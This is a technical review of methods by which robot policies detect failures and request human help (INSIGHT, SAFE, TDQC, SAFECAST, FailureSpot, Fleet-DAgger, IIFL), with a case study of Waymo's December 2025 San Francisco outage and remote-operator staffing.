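π0-FAST produces movements much as a language model produces text, by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. KnowNo's planner puts its whole decision into one letter from A to E, so five probabilities describe its doubt. π0-FAST needs a whole string of tokens for each short stretch of movement, and the length of the string varies. The tokens encode the overall shape of the movement over time, so no single token corresponds to a single motion of the arm.

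There is also no set of correct answers like the one used to calibrate KnowNo. A robot arm can reach for a carrot along many good paths, each with its own token sequence, so a low probability for the chosen sequence may only mean that others would have worked too.

Some of the model's uncertainty is irrelevant to the task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that moves without holding anything. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random along the way, the model will be uncertain whether to open or close it, although either choice is harmless.

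A VLA's errors often build up gradually, as when an arm drifts out of line with the object it is about to grasp, whereas a planner that picks the wrong bowl makes one identifiable mistake.

### Four signals for each token

For every token, INSIGHT records four numbers:

- **Entropy** is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
- **Negative log-probability** is −log p for the token the model chose. It is high when even the chosen token was unlikely.
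- **The aleatoric estimate** is high when several tokens have similar support.
- **The epistemic estimate** is high when no token has much support.

The last two come from the raw scores that the model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion makes the probabilities add up to one, which discards how high the scores were to begin with. INSIGHT takes the K highest scores, α₁ to α_K, and their sum α₀, and calculates

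epistemic = K / Σ(α_k + 1)

aleatoric = −Σ (α_k / α₀) × [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.

Suppose two tokens each score 2 in one situation and 20 in another. Each token has a 50% probability in both situations, so the entropy is the same. But the epistemic estimate is 0.33 in the first and 0.05 in the second, because the model has far more support for both tokens in the second. The aleatoric estimate is high in both, at 0.58 and 0.68.

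A transformer takes the four numbers for every token in a step and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A step is one cycle in which the robot looks, generates a stretch of movement and carries it out. The transformer has about 300,000 parameters, far fewer than the VLA it monitors.

### Labelling every step or only the outcome

Karli and colleagues trained the transformer in two ways. In the first, an expert looked at the camera image and proposed movement at each step and marked the step as needing help if the movement would not bring the task closer to completion. This labeling takes a lot of work, and two experts might disagree about what counts as progress.

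The second way needs only the outcome of each run. Training assumes that a successful run needed no help at any step and that a failed run needed help at least once. The computer combines the raw step scores ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on into one score for the run:

run score = (1/6) × log Σ exp(6 × ℓ_t)

The run score is close to the highest step score. For example, step scores of −2, −2 and 1 give a run score of about 1, although their average is −1. One high-scoring step is therefore enough to mark the whole run as a likely failure, and the model can gradually learn to identify such steps during training.

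### What the triggers did in 1,000 steps

A robot arm in a toy kitchen performed four tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. After adapting π0-FAST to this robot with new demonstrations, Karli and colleagues recorded 160 runs in familiar conditions and 469 with objects in new positions or orientations, or with objects the model had not seen. Another 500 runs came from a separately trained copy of π0-FAST in a simulator.

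Karli and colleagues compared INSIGHT with a threshold set by conformal prediction. They applied this threshold to a single uncertainty value for the whole string, such as its entropy, and calibrated it to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

The published accuracy, precision and recall for the familiar runs imply that about 272 of every 1,000 steps needed help. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from averages over ten splits of the data.

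| Trigger | Needed requests | Missed steps | Needless requests | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal entropy threshold | 222 | 50 | 466 | 262 |
| INSIGHT, trained on steps | 213 | 59 | 53 | 675 |
| INSIGHT, trained on outcomes | 50 | 222 | 9 | 719 |

The conformal threshold met its guarantee, missing 18% of the steps that needed help, but it was nearly useless for deciding when to ask because it triggered a request at 69% of all steps. Random requests at the same rate would have missed about 85 of the steps that needed help instead of 50, and about 500 requests would have been needless instead of 466.

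The fault lies in the score, because a conformal threshold can compensate for a poor score only by triggering more help requests, as KnowNo's did with GPT-3.5. The transformer used three more signals and was trained on labeled examples of trouble, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage comes from processing the tokens in sequence. An engineer could also apply conformal prediction to the transformer's score, which would give a guarantee with far fewer needless requests.

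The model trained on outcomes scores poorly in this table, but counting by steps understates its usefulness. A failing run usually contains many steps that need help, and a person who takes over at the first request makes later requests unnecessary. This model requested help in 73% of the failing runs and about 10% of the successful ones. The model trained on steps requested help in 96% of the failing runs and about 40% of the successful ones. The conformal threshold calibrated on step labels triggered at least one request in every run.

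### When the first request comes

A separate comparison measured how soon each trigger fired in failing runs. Dividing the number of requests by the request rate suggests that the runs lasted about 15 steps.

| Trigger | First request in a failing run | Requests per failing run | Requests per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, trained on steps | step 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Conformal entropy threshold, calibrated on outcomes | step 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
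| INSIGHT, trained on outcomes | step 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The model trained on steps gave the earliest warning and interrupted successful runs most often. Karli and colleagues observed that it often reacted as the gripper began to drift away from the object. The model trained on outcomes tended to respond only to stronger and longer-lasting signs, and sometimes triggered a help request only after the task had stalled.

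These figures do not include the step at which each failure began, so they do not show whether the requests came in time. The conformal row is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. In that row, the threshold fired at 3% of steps in successful runs and 12% in failing ones, but its precision and recall on the familiar runs imply that it fired at about 64% of steps.

### New positions, new objects and a simulator

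With objects in new places, about 430 of every 1,000 steps needed help. The model trained on steps missed about 246 of them (57%, compared with 22% in familiar conditions) and made about 69 needless requests. The model trained on outcomes missed about 389. The conformal threshold missed about 108, or 25%, which is above its 20% limit, and made about 392 needless requests. Its guarantee, like KnowNo's, does not cover such a change of conditions.

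The decline was smaller when measured per run. The model trained on steps still requested help in 91% of failing runs, but it now also did so in about half of the successful ones.

In the simulator, a model trained on step labels from the familiar real runs detected only 39% of failing runs. When its training data also included the shifted real runs, it detected 72%, and 85% of the runs it flagged had failed. A model trained on the simulator's own runs detected 91%. The signals therefore partly carry over from a real kitchen to a simulated one, even with a different copy of π0-FAST. But the more varied training data did not help everywhere. Recall was 70% on a mixed test of familiar and shifted runs, below the 78% on the original familiar test.

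Nobody responded to the robot's requests in these tests, or to the alarms in tests of the four failure detectors described below. The detectors' developers suggest that an alarm could summon a person, but they scored the alarms against the outcomes of runs the robot carried out alone. UPS, by contrast, learned from people who took over when the robot asked.

### Reading the model's internal state (SAFE)

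Many VLAs don't produce token probabilities. π0, for example, refines random noise into a movement, much as a diffusion policy does. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need them because it uses the hidden state, the long list of numbers inside the VLA just before it produces a movement.

When Gu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of π0-FAST, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. In one run, a robot carried a pot normally and then dropped it, and the model's hidden state moved into this region. The overlap between tasks suggested that one detector could work for many tasks, including new ones. Their detector, SAFE, is a network of one or two layers that reads the hidden state at each step and outputs a failure score. It learns only from whole runs labelled as successes or failures.

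SAFE also uses conformal prediction, but with the opposite target to the method in INSIGHT's comparison. Its threshold varies over the course of a run and is calibrated only on successful runs. At a setting of 10%, at most 10% of new successful runs should ever cross the threshold. This limits needless requests for help but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures.

Gu and colleagues used ROC-AUC to measure how well each score ranks runs. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks not in the training data, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%. Simple summaries of token uncertainty, such as average entropy, reached 54% to 62% on the two VLAs that produce tokens. The best competing method, which compares the hidden state with stored examples of success and failure, reached 74%.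 SAFE was the most consistent method across settings, though it was not the best in every one.

It is also fast, adding less than a millisecond per decision. Triggers that compare several proposed movements need more computation. Generating ten proposals instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

To judge the timing of alarms, Gu and colleagues marked the moment in each failed run when a person would say that the robot had failed or needed help. At some settings, SAFE's alarms came earlier than that moment on average, but the setting that gives the earliest alarms also interrupts more successful runs. In two failed runs shown from a real arm, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

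### A success estimate that changes during the run

SAFE's score is not a probability, so a value of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of failure. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a detector to estimate the probability of success at every step. Their method, TDQC, minimises

loss = Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)²

where f_t is the estimate at step t, T is the last step, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Only the last estimate learns directly from the outcome. Each earlier one learns from the next, as in ThriftyDAgger's risk score. But ThriftyDAgger never sets a target of zero, while here the last step of every failed run has one.

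The Brier score is the average squared difference between such estimates and the outcomes, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. In a set of runs on a real Franka arm, half of them successful, SAFE's recurrent version, which remembers earlier steps, scored 0.288 on new tasks, worse than always answering "50%". With the new training, the same network scored 0.215.

TDQC can also work from action probabilities alone, so it can be used when a company sells access to a VLA without revealing its hidden states. The table gives the ROC-AUC on new tasks for four VLAs.

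| VLA and robot | Best simple uncertainty score | Hidden state, SAFE | Hidden state, TDQC | Probabilities only, TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 56% | 69% | 65% | 73% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 53% | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| UniVLA, simulated | 57% | 68% | 64% | 70% |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 63% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 50% | 57% | 68% | 57% |
| π0, simulated | – | 65% | 83% | – |

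Token probabilities are quite informative when a trained network follows them over time but nearly useless when averaged, which agrees with INSIGHT's results. The new training method greatly improved the hidden-state detector in two settings, but made little difference or did slightly worse in the others. With SAFE's simpler network, it ranked new tasks worse than ordinary training did in all six settings. Results also varied widely depending on which tasks were held back for testing.

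The estimates improve as a run goes on. TDQC does about as well as ordinary training early in a run and better later. The failure score can also fall again if the robot recovers from a problem. In one successful simulated run, the score rose around step 140, when the robot got stuck while dropping a tin of soup into a basket. It fell after the robot recovered around step 275 and rose again at step 336 as the robot reached for a second tin. A person called at step 140 might have found that the robot needed help, or that it would soon have freed itself.

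Such a detector may work poorly outside the setting it was trained in. One trained on simulated OpenVLA runs had a ROC-AUC of only 54% on the real WidowX arm, compared with 73% for a detector trained on that arm. Like ASkDAgger, these detectors also need failures to learn from. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues removed 90% of the failed runs from one training set, the ROC-AUC fell from 83% to 59%.

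### Clutter and reworded instructions (SAFECAST)

SAFE's limit on needless requests assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when new runs differ by adding distracting objects, changing the lighting, moving the robot's starting position and rewording instructions. Their method, also called SAFECAST, uses the same kind of detector as SAFE but includes runs with distractors and reworded instructions in both training and calibration.

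F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is high only when both are high. At the 10% setting, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.81 on simulated runs with π0, and SAFECAST had 0.90. Detectors for π0 caught nearly every failure in these tests. If these two did so at the 10% setting, their scores imply false alarms in about 27% of successful runs for SAFE, far above its 10% limit, and about 13% for SAFECAST.

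On a real arm with π0, SAFE and SAFECAST missed most failures. SAFE's F1 at the same setting was 0.17, which implies that it caught roughly one failure in ten. SAFECAST's F1 was 0.30, which implies roughly two in ten. With π0-FAST on the same arm, both caught about half of the failures. The calibration data for π0 on the real arm included only 14 successful runs in ordinary conditions, so the threshold was uncertain.

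Averaged over nine settings from 10% to 90%, the F1 scores were as follows:

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

For π0 on the real arm, raising an alarm in every run gives a higher F1 score than either detector. This is partly because 58% of those runs failed, so most of the alarms would be correct. F1 also gives no credit for leaving a successful run alone, which is the main reason to have a detector. Even so, a supervisor of this robot would have done better watching every run than relying on either detector at its stricter settings.

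Adding more kinds of variation, such as coloured tabletops and passive-voice instructions, generally did not help further. A detector trained in simulation, where data is easier to collect, and calibrated on real runs averaged an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs. The scores are calculated for each run as a whole, so they do not measure whether the alarms came in time.

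### When the failure begins (FailureSpot)

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as failure. If a robot carries a pot normally for 59 steps and drops it at step 60, the 59 good steps are labeled as failure too. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this blurs the boundary between normal work and failure, so the alarm comes too early in some runs and too late in others.

They went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked where the robot first clearly departed from its task. If the robot recovered and succeeded, only the steps between the departure and the recovery count as failure. INSIGHT's training on outcomes would label those steps as needing no help because the run succeeded.

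Because such labels are expensive, FailureSpot starts with a rough signal that requires no human labelling. A VLA usually plans more steps than it carries out before planning again, so successive plans overlap, and FailureSpot measures how much they differ. It combines this measure with the size of the movements to train a first detector. A person then labels, step by step, the runs for which the detector's predictions are least certain. These make up 15% of the runs on three training tasks.

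The table gives the ROC-AUC for individual steps on seven new tasks, using the better version of each detector.

| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 77% | 82% | 68% |
| FailureSpot | 91% | 86% | 67% |

The gain is large for π0, small for π0-FAST and absent for OpenVLA. Both detectors performed close to chance when ranking whole OpenVLA runs. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare.

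The rough signal alone was worse than guessing for π0, at 31% for the simpler network. It treats inconsistent or large movements as signs of failure, but π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent plans. When π0-FAST fails, it tends to swing its arm about, while OpenVLA tends to stop moving. A trigger designed around how one model fails can therefore do worse than chance on another.

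At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average marked start of the failure, though alarms in individual runs may still have been late. Ma and colleagues' accuracy measure counts an alarm before the marked start as an error, even if the run later fails, but a person on call might welcome that alarm. If a glass is about to slip, a forecast is more useful than an exact record of when it slipped. Labelling the earlier steps with the eventual outcome, as SAFE does, is a reasonable way to learn such a forecast. If a robot is merely stuck, an alarm at the moment it gets stuck is early enough and avoids calling someone while it is still working normally.

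## Many robots and few operators (Fleet-DAgger and the Waymo outage)

When many robots share a few operators, robots may ask for help at the same time, and some may have to wait. A needless request takes up an operator's time and can also delay help for a robot that is about to fail. Participants in the ThriftyDAgger study spent 58% of the session steering, even with only three robots. Monitors such as Sirius-Fleet's determine when a robot should ask for help, but a fleet also needs a rule for which robot to help first.

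In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared several such rules for N robots and M people, with far fewer people than robots. Each person can help only one robot at a time. A robot may get into a state from which it cannot continue, such as lying on its side, which the researchers call a constraint violation. It then stays idle until a person performs a hard reset, for example by putting it back on its feet. In any other state, the person helps by steering, and the computer adds the person's actions to the training data. Because all the robots use the same policy, a correction given to one improves the policy for all of them.

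### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues judge a rule by how much the fleet achieves for the help it receives:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the Fleet-DAgger experiments, the reward is the number of completed tasks, and human time is the number of steps people spend steering and resetting robots, in hundreds. If 100 robots and 10 people complete 2,000 tasks with 50,000 steps of help, the return is (10/100) × 2,000 / (1 + 500), or about 0.40. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

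The formula counts the time people spend helping, but not the time they spend on duty. Adding ten operators who never helped a robot to the same fleet would double M, and so double the return. The measure works for comparing rules with a fixed staff, but it is a poor guide to how many people to employ.

### Who gets help first

At every time step, the computer assigns people to robots as follows:

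1. It gives each robot a priority score.
2. Anyone performing a reset finishes it, and anyone steering continues for a minimum time, so that people do not jump back and forth between robots.
3. After that, a person stays if the robot still has high priority. Otherwise, they move to the highest-ranking robot that has no help.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

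The researchers' own ranking, C.U.R., puts constraint violations first, then uncertainty, then risk. It measures uncertainty as disagreement within an ensemble, and risk as the probability of a constraint violation, estimated by a separate network trained on recorded failures. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, one of the rankings they compared it with, puts uncertain robots first and failed ones second, and ignores risk.

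In this invented example, the threshold is 0.05 for disagreement and 0.5 for risk:

| Robot | Disagreement | Risk | Place under C.U.R. | Place under Fleet-EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fallen over | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| B, in an unfamiliar state | 0.12 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| C, in a slightly unfamiliar state | 0.07 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| D, in a familiar state but losing its balance | 0.01 | 0.8 | 4 | no help |
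| E, walking normally | 0.01 | 0.1 | no help | no help |

With two people, C.U.R. sends one to reset A and the other to steer B. Robot D correctly signals that it is about to fall, but both people are busy, so its request has no effect.

C.U.R. makes one exception, leaving failed robots where they are for the first 250 to 2,500 steps, depending on the task. The policy is still poor then, so the operators spend their time steering the robots that are still working, which produces training data.

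### One hundred simulated robots

The main experiment had 100 robots and 10 operators, and ran for 10,000 steps. The three tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robot hand. The operators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rankings throughout training on all three tasks, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times theirs.

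Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with operators available only for resets. The table shows the number of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Which robots got steering help in training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger's choice | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
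| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger's choice | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R.'s choice | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The expert program in full control | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random allocation, set to use about as much human time as C.U.R., produced a policy about as good as C.U.R.'s for two-legged walking and a better one for the cube task. The robots evidently learned a lot from steering help, whichever robot received it. C.U.R. had a clearer advantage in keeping the fleet productive while the robots learned. On the cube task, that advantage was smaller and C.U.R. needed more resets than the other rankings. The researchers suspect that robots that got their cube back quickly had more chances to drop it.

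Fleet-DAgger also varied the number of operators. With only one, the walking robots failed faster than the operator could reset them, and idle time became very large. The robots completed more tasks with more operators, but only slightly more with 50 than with 25, and the return was highest with ten. On the cube task, having five operators or 50 made little difference. Removing any part of the C.U.R. ranking lowered both the number of completed tasks and the final return.

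### Four real arms and two people

In the physical test, four robot arms at two sites half a mile apart each pushed a small cube to a goal. Two people steered them over the internet when needed, and resets meant moving the cube by hand. C.U.R. again completed the most tasks and had the highest return, with fewer resets and less idle time, but only by a small margin. The researchers did the steering and resetting themselves, and each method had only three trials.

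Hoque and colleagues give two likely reasons for the small margin. Risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from the exact positions available in simulation. And people, unlike the programs, may choose any of several equally good pushes, so the networks disagree in states where no help is needed.

### Operators with different habits (IIFL)

A larger staff makes this second problem worse, because each operator may do the task differently. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ordinary policy with an energy model, a network that scores a possible action in a given situation. The score is called energy, and good actions have low energy. If some operators go left around an obstacle and others go right, both directions can have low energy while straight ahead has high energy.

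Plain ensemble disagreement would again be high at such a choice, so IIFL trains two energy models and compares their scores instead:

uncertainty = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions drawn from model 1 + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions drawn from model 2

Here E₁ and E₂ are the energies that the two models give to the same action. Suppose both models give left and right an energy of 1 each. The difference is then zero for either action, so the robot does not ask for help. In an unfamiliar place, model 1 might give left an energy of 1 and right 6, while model 2 gives left 6 and right 1. Each model then nearly always draws an action that the other scores 5 points worse, and the uncertainty is almost 10.

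Datta and colleagues tested IIFL on four arms that pushed a cube around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one operator always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. These are averages over three trials:

| Method | Tasks completed | Resets | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, resets only | 2.0 | 51.0 | – |
| Ordinary policy with steering help | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
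| Energy model, resets only | 20.3 | 35.3 | – |
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

The energy model did better without steering help than the ordinary policy did with it, so much of IIFL's lead comes from the model rather than better-timed requests. A simulation of 100 cube-stacking robots gives stronger evidence that the requests help. In it, IIFL stacked 26.7 cubes on average, the ordinary policy with help stacked 7.0, and the energy model with help sent to random robots stacked none.

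However, choosing an action with an energy model took 82 times as much computing time as with the ordinary policy, or about half a second more.

### A power cut in San Francisco

Fleet-DAgger's model assumes that operators switch between robots instantly, that the network causes no delays, and that each robot works independently. The last assumption can fail badly in a real fleet, because one event may confuse many robots at once.

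On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. In the December outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in a day, and their confirmation requests came faster than staff could answer.

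Waymo (2026) gives a timeline of the outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests for help rose far above normal and answers took longer. The cars wait until someone answers, so some stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

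Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how often a car was stuck waiting for an answer about a dark traffic light.

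*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Seven reports describe Waymos blocking public transport.

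The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending new rides did not immediately free the cars already on the street. In one incident at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo out of the way.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone, even though they knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

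Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account partly supports this view, because the cars could usually handle dark traffic lights. But the software also determined when a car requested help and what it did while waiting.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

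Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the traffic lights are dark. They then send fewer requests, because one update from the company replaces many separate answers to the same question. A new alert warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. According to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo described further changes at a city hearing in March 2026, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

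The regional marker removes the cause of this surge, but Waymo would need other measures for smoke, flooding or an earthquake. The cars also now make more decisions at dark junctions without a human check. Whether that is safer depends on how often human checks corrected wrong decisions, and Waymo keeps that figure confidential.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when local officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announces standards for remote staff and a duty to report immobilised vehicles. It mentions no time limit for answering the cars' own requests for help.

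San Francisco had asked for more, including compulsory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The California Public Utilities Commission has so far concentrated on other matters. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

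### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

The latest official staffing figure comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026), which reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, or 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per car per hour if the whole fleet is on the road. The figure may be out of date, since Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week across all its cities in February and about 357,000 a week in California alone by September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

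Each request goes to a free agent with the right training, rather than to an agent watching that particular car, according to Waymo's letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo says that answers take seconds on average and that the car usually resolves the problem itself before the answer arrives. If so, many requests turn out to be unnecessary, though a car may still be right to ask early in case it cannot.

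Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for that rate, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, proposed a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet in February, that ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty at once, most of them with little to do on an ordinary day.

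### When every robot asks at once

An ordinary day is a poor guide to how many operators a fleet needs. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, each robot asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The requests add up to 100 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 1.7 operators. The fleet has three operators, who can answer 180 requests an hour. If the robots ask at random and independently of one another, the average wait is under 15 seconds.

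Then one event, such as a power cut, makes every robot request help ten times as often. The operators receive 1,000 requests an hour and can still answer only 180, so the backlog grows by 820 an hour. Keeping up would take 17 operators. If requests return to normal after an hour, the three operators can clear only 80 old requests an hour alongside the new ones, so clearing the backlog takes more than ten hours.

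That calculation assumes that robots keep sending new requests while they wait for earlier answers. If each robot stops until it gets an answer, as the Waymo cars did, the backlog cannot exceed 100, but most of the fleet ends up stopped. About half the robots are stopped within six minutes. The fleet settles at 18 working robots, which together produce the 180 requests an hour that the operators can answer. The other 82 are stopped, and each request takes about 27 minutes from start to finish.

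A single hour like this would hardly change the fleet's average request rate over a year. If each robot asks for help once an hour on average, three operators can easily serve the fleet when the requests come at unrelated times, but they would be overwhelmed if all the robots asked at once. To choose a staff size, an engineer needs to know how many robots are likely to ask at the same moment and what kinds of events could cause that.

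The same problem affects the thresholds for requesting help. When all the robots in a fleet share one policy, a scene that makes one robot uncertain will probably make the others uncertain too. A threshold calibrated to produce requests at 1% of steps on ordinary days may produce them at 50% of steps during a blackout. Most of those requests would go unanswered, even if they were all justified, because there are so few operators.

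A company can also reduce the demand for help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator's office that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can put fewer cars into service, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Taking cars out of service helps most early on, while they can still drive to a depot.

### What a robot should do while it waits

A car that stops in a traffic lane creates a hazard that grows the longer it waits. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that waits for help by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

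Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. That could matter in a power cut, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. But Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests. A car with a working connection but nobody free to answer also needs a fallback, such as a time limit after which it pulls over or treats the intersection as a four-way stop.

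Where a robot asks for help also matters. A car that sends its request as it approaches a dark junction may still be able to turn off or park if no answer comes. Once it has stopped at the front of a queue of traffic, it has few safe choices left. Smith also notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff free them matters. C.U.R. would not find that order because it ranks each robot by its own condition, not by what it is blocking.

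Long waits also raise the threshold for asking, which is the chance of failure above which a request is worthwhile. If a long queue makes a request four times as burdensome, the 5% threshold for a breakable glass becomes 20%. Robots that can track the length of the queue could therefore raise their thresholds as it grows. They would then act alone in more of the doubtful cases, at a time when unusual conditions may have made their estimates of the danger less reliable. A robot that can first move somewhere harmless can keep the lower threshold, because waiting there does less harm.

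## What alerts do to the operator (a field study with a walking robot)

An operator who is free to answer a request may still be unable to help, or may need longer to understand the scene than the robot can wait. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to account for the first problem, that the operator may be unable to help. Their policy learns how well the robot is likely to do alone and how much a person is likely to help. They tested it outdoors on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics.

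### When help is worth asking for

The work builds on a simulator study of how much people's help is worth, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 27 people watched a tracked robot explore four tunnels. They could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

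Operators with some experience improved on what the robot did alone, but the 11 novices made no statistically significant improvement. In one tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than after people intervened. The robot had worked normally there until it took a wrong turn near the end, which few participants noticed.

A robot could not have identified the good helpers by asking how confident they were. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced operators at 6.8, and those in between at 4.2. Only 19 people answered that question, and only five of the 27 operators counted as experienced.

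The rule for when to ask about a breakable glass assumed that the person can always prevent the failure. Without that assumption, the robot should ask when

(chance of success with help − chance of success alone) × R > 1

where R is how many times worse a failure is than a request. With R = 20, help has to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Two invented situations show how this differs from asking whenever the robot is unsure:

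| Situation | Success alone | Success with help | Gain | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick dust hides the tunnel from the robot's cameras and so from the operator | 40% | 42% | 2 points | no |
| The robot hesitates at a puddle that a person recognises at once | 85% | 97% | 12 points | yes |

A robot that requested help based on uncertainty alone would ask about the dust before it asked about the puddle. But if failure in the dust could damage the robot, the robot should stop or turn back. Jiang and colleagues' policy doesn't allow this, because it chooses only between exploring and asking.

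### Learning from logged missions

The policy is a neural network that takes as input the robot's recent speed, movement and progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. One of its three outputs predicts how much progress the robot will make alone, and another predicts how much it will make after a person intervenes. The third assigns a value to exploring and a value to asking, and the robot does whichever has the higher value.

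The two predictions therefore don't trigger alerts directly. Training the network to make them helps it pick out the information that the third output needs. Jiang and colleagues found that the finished policy's alerts were concentrated in situations where the robot was unlikely to progress alone. Among those situations, the policy sent alerts more often when it predicted that a person would help.

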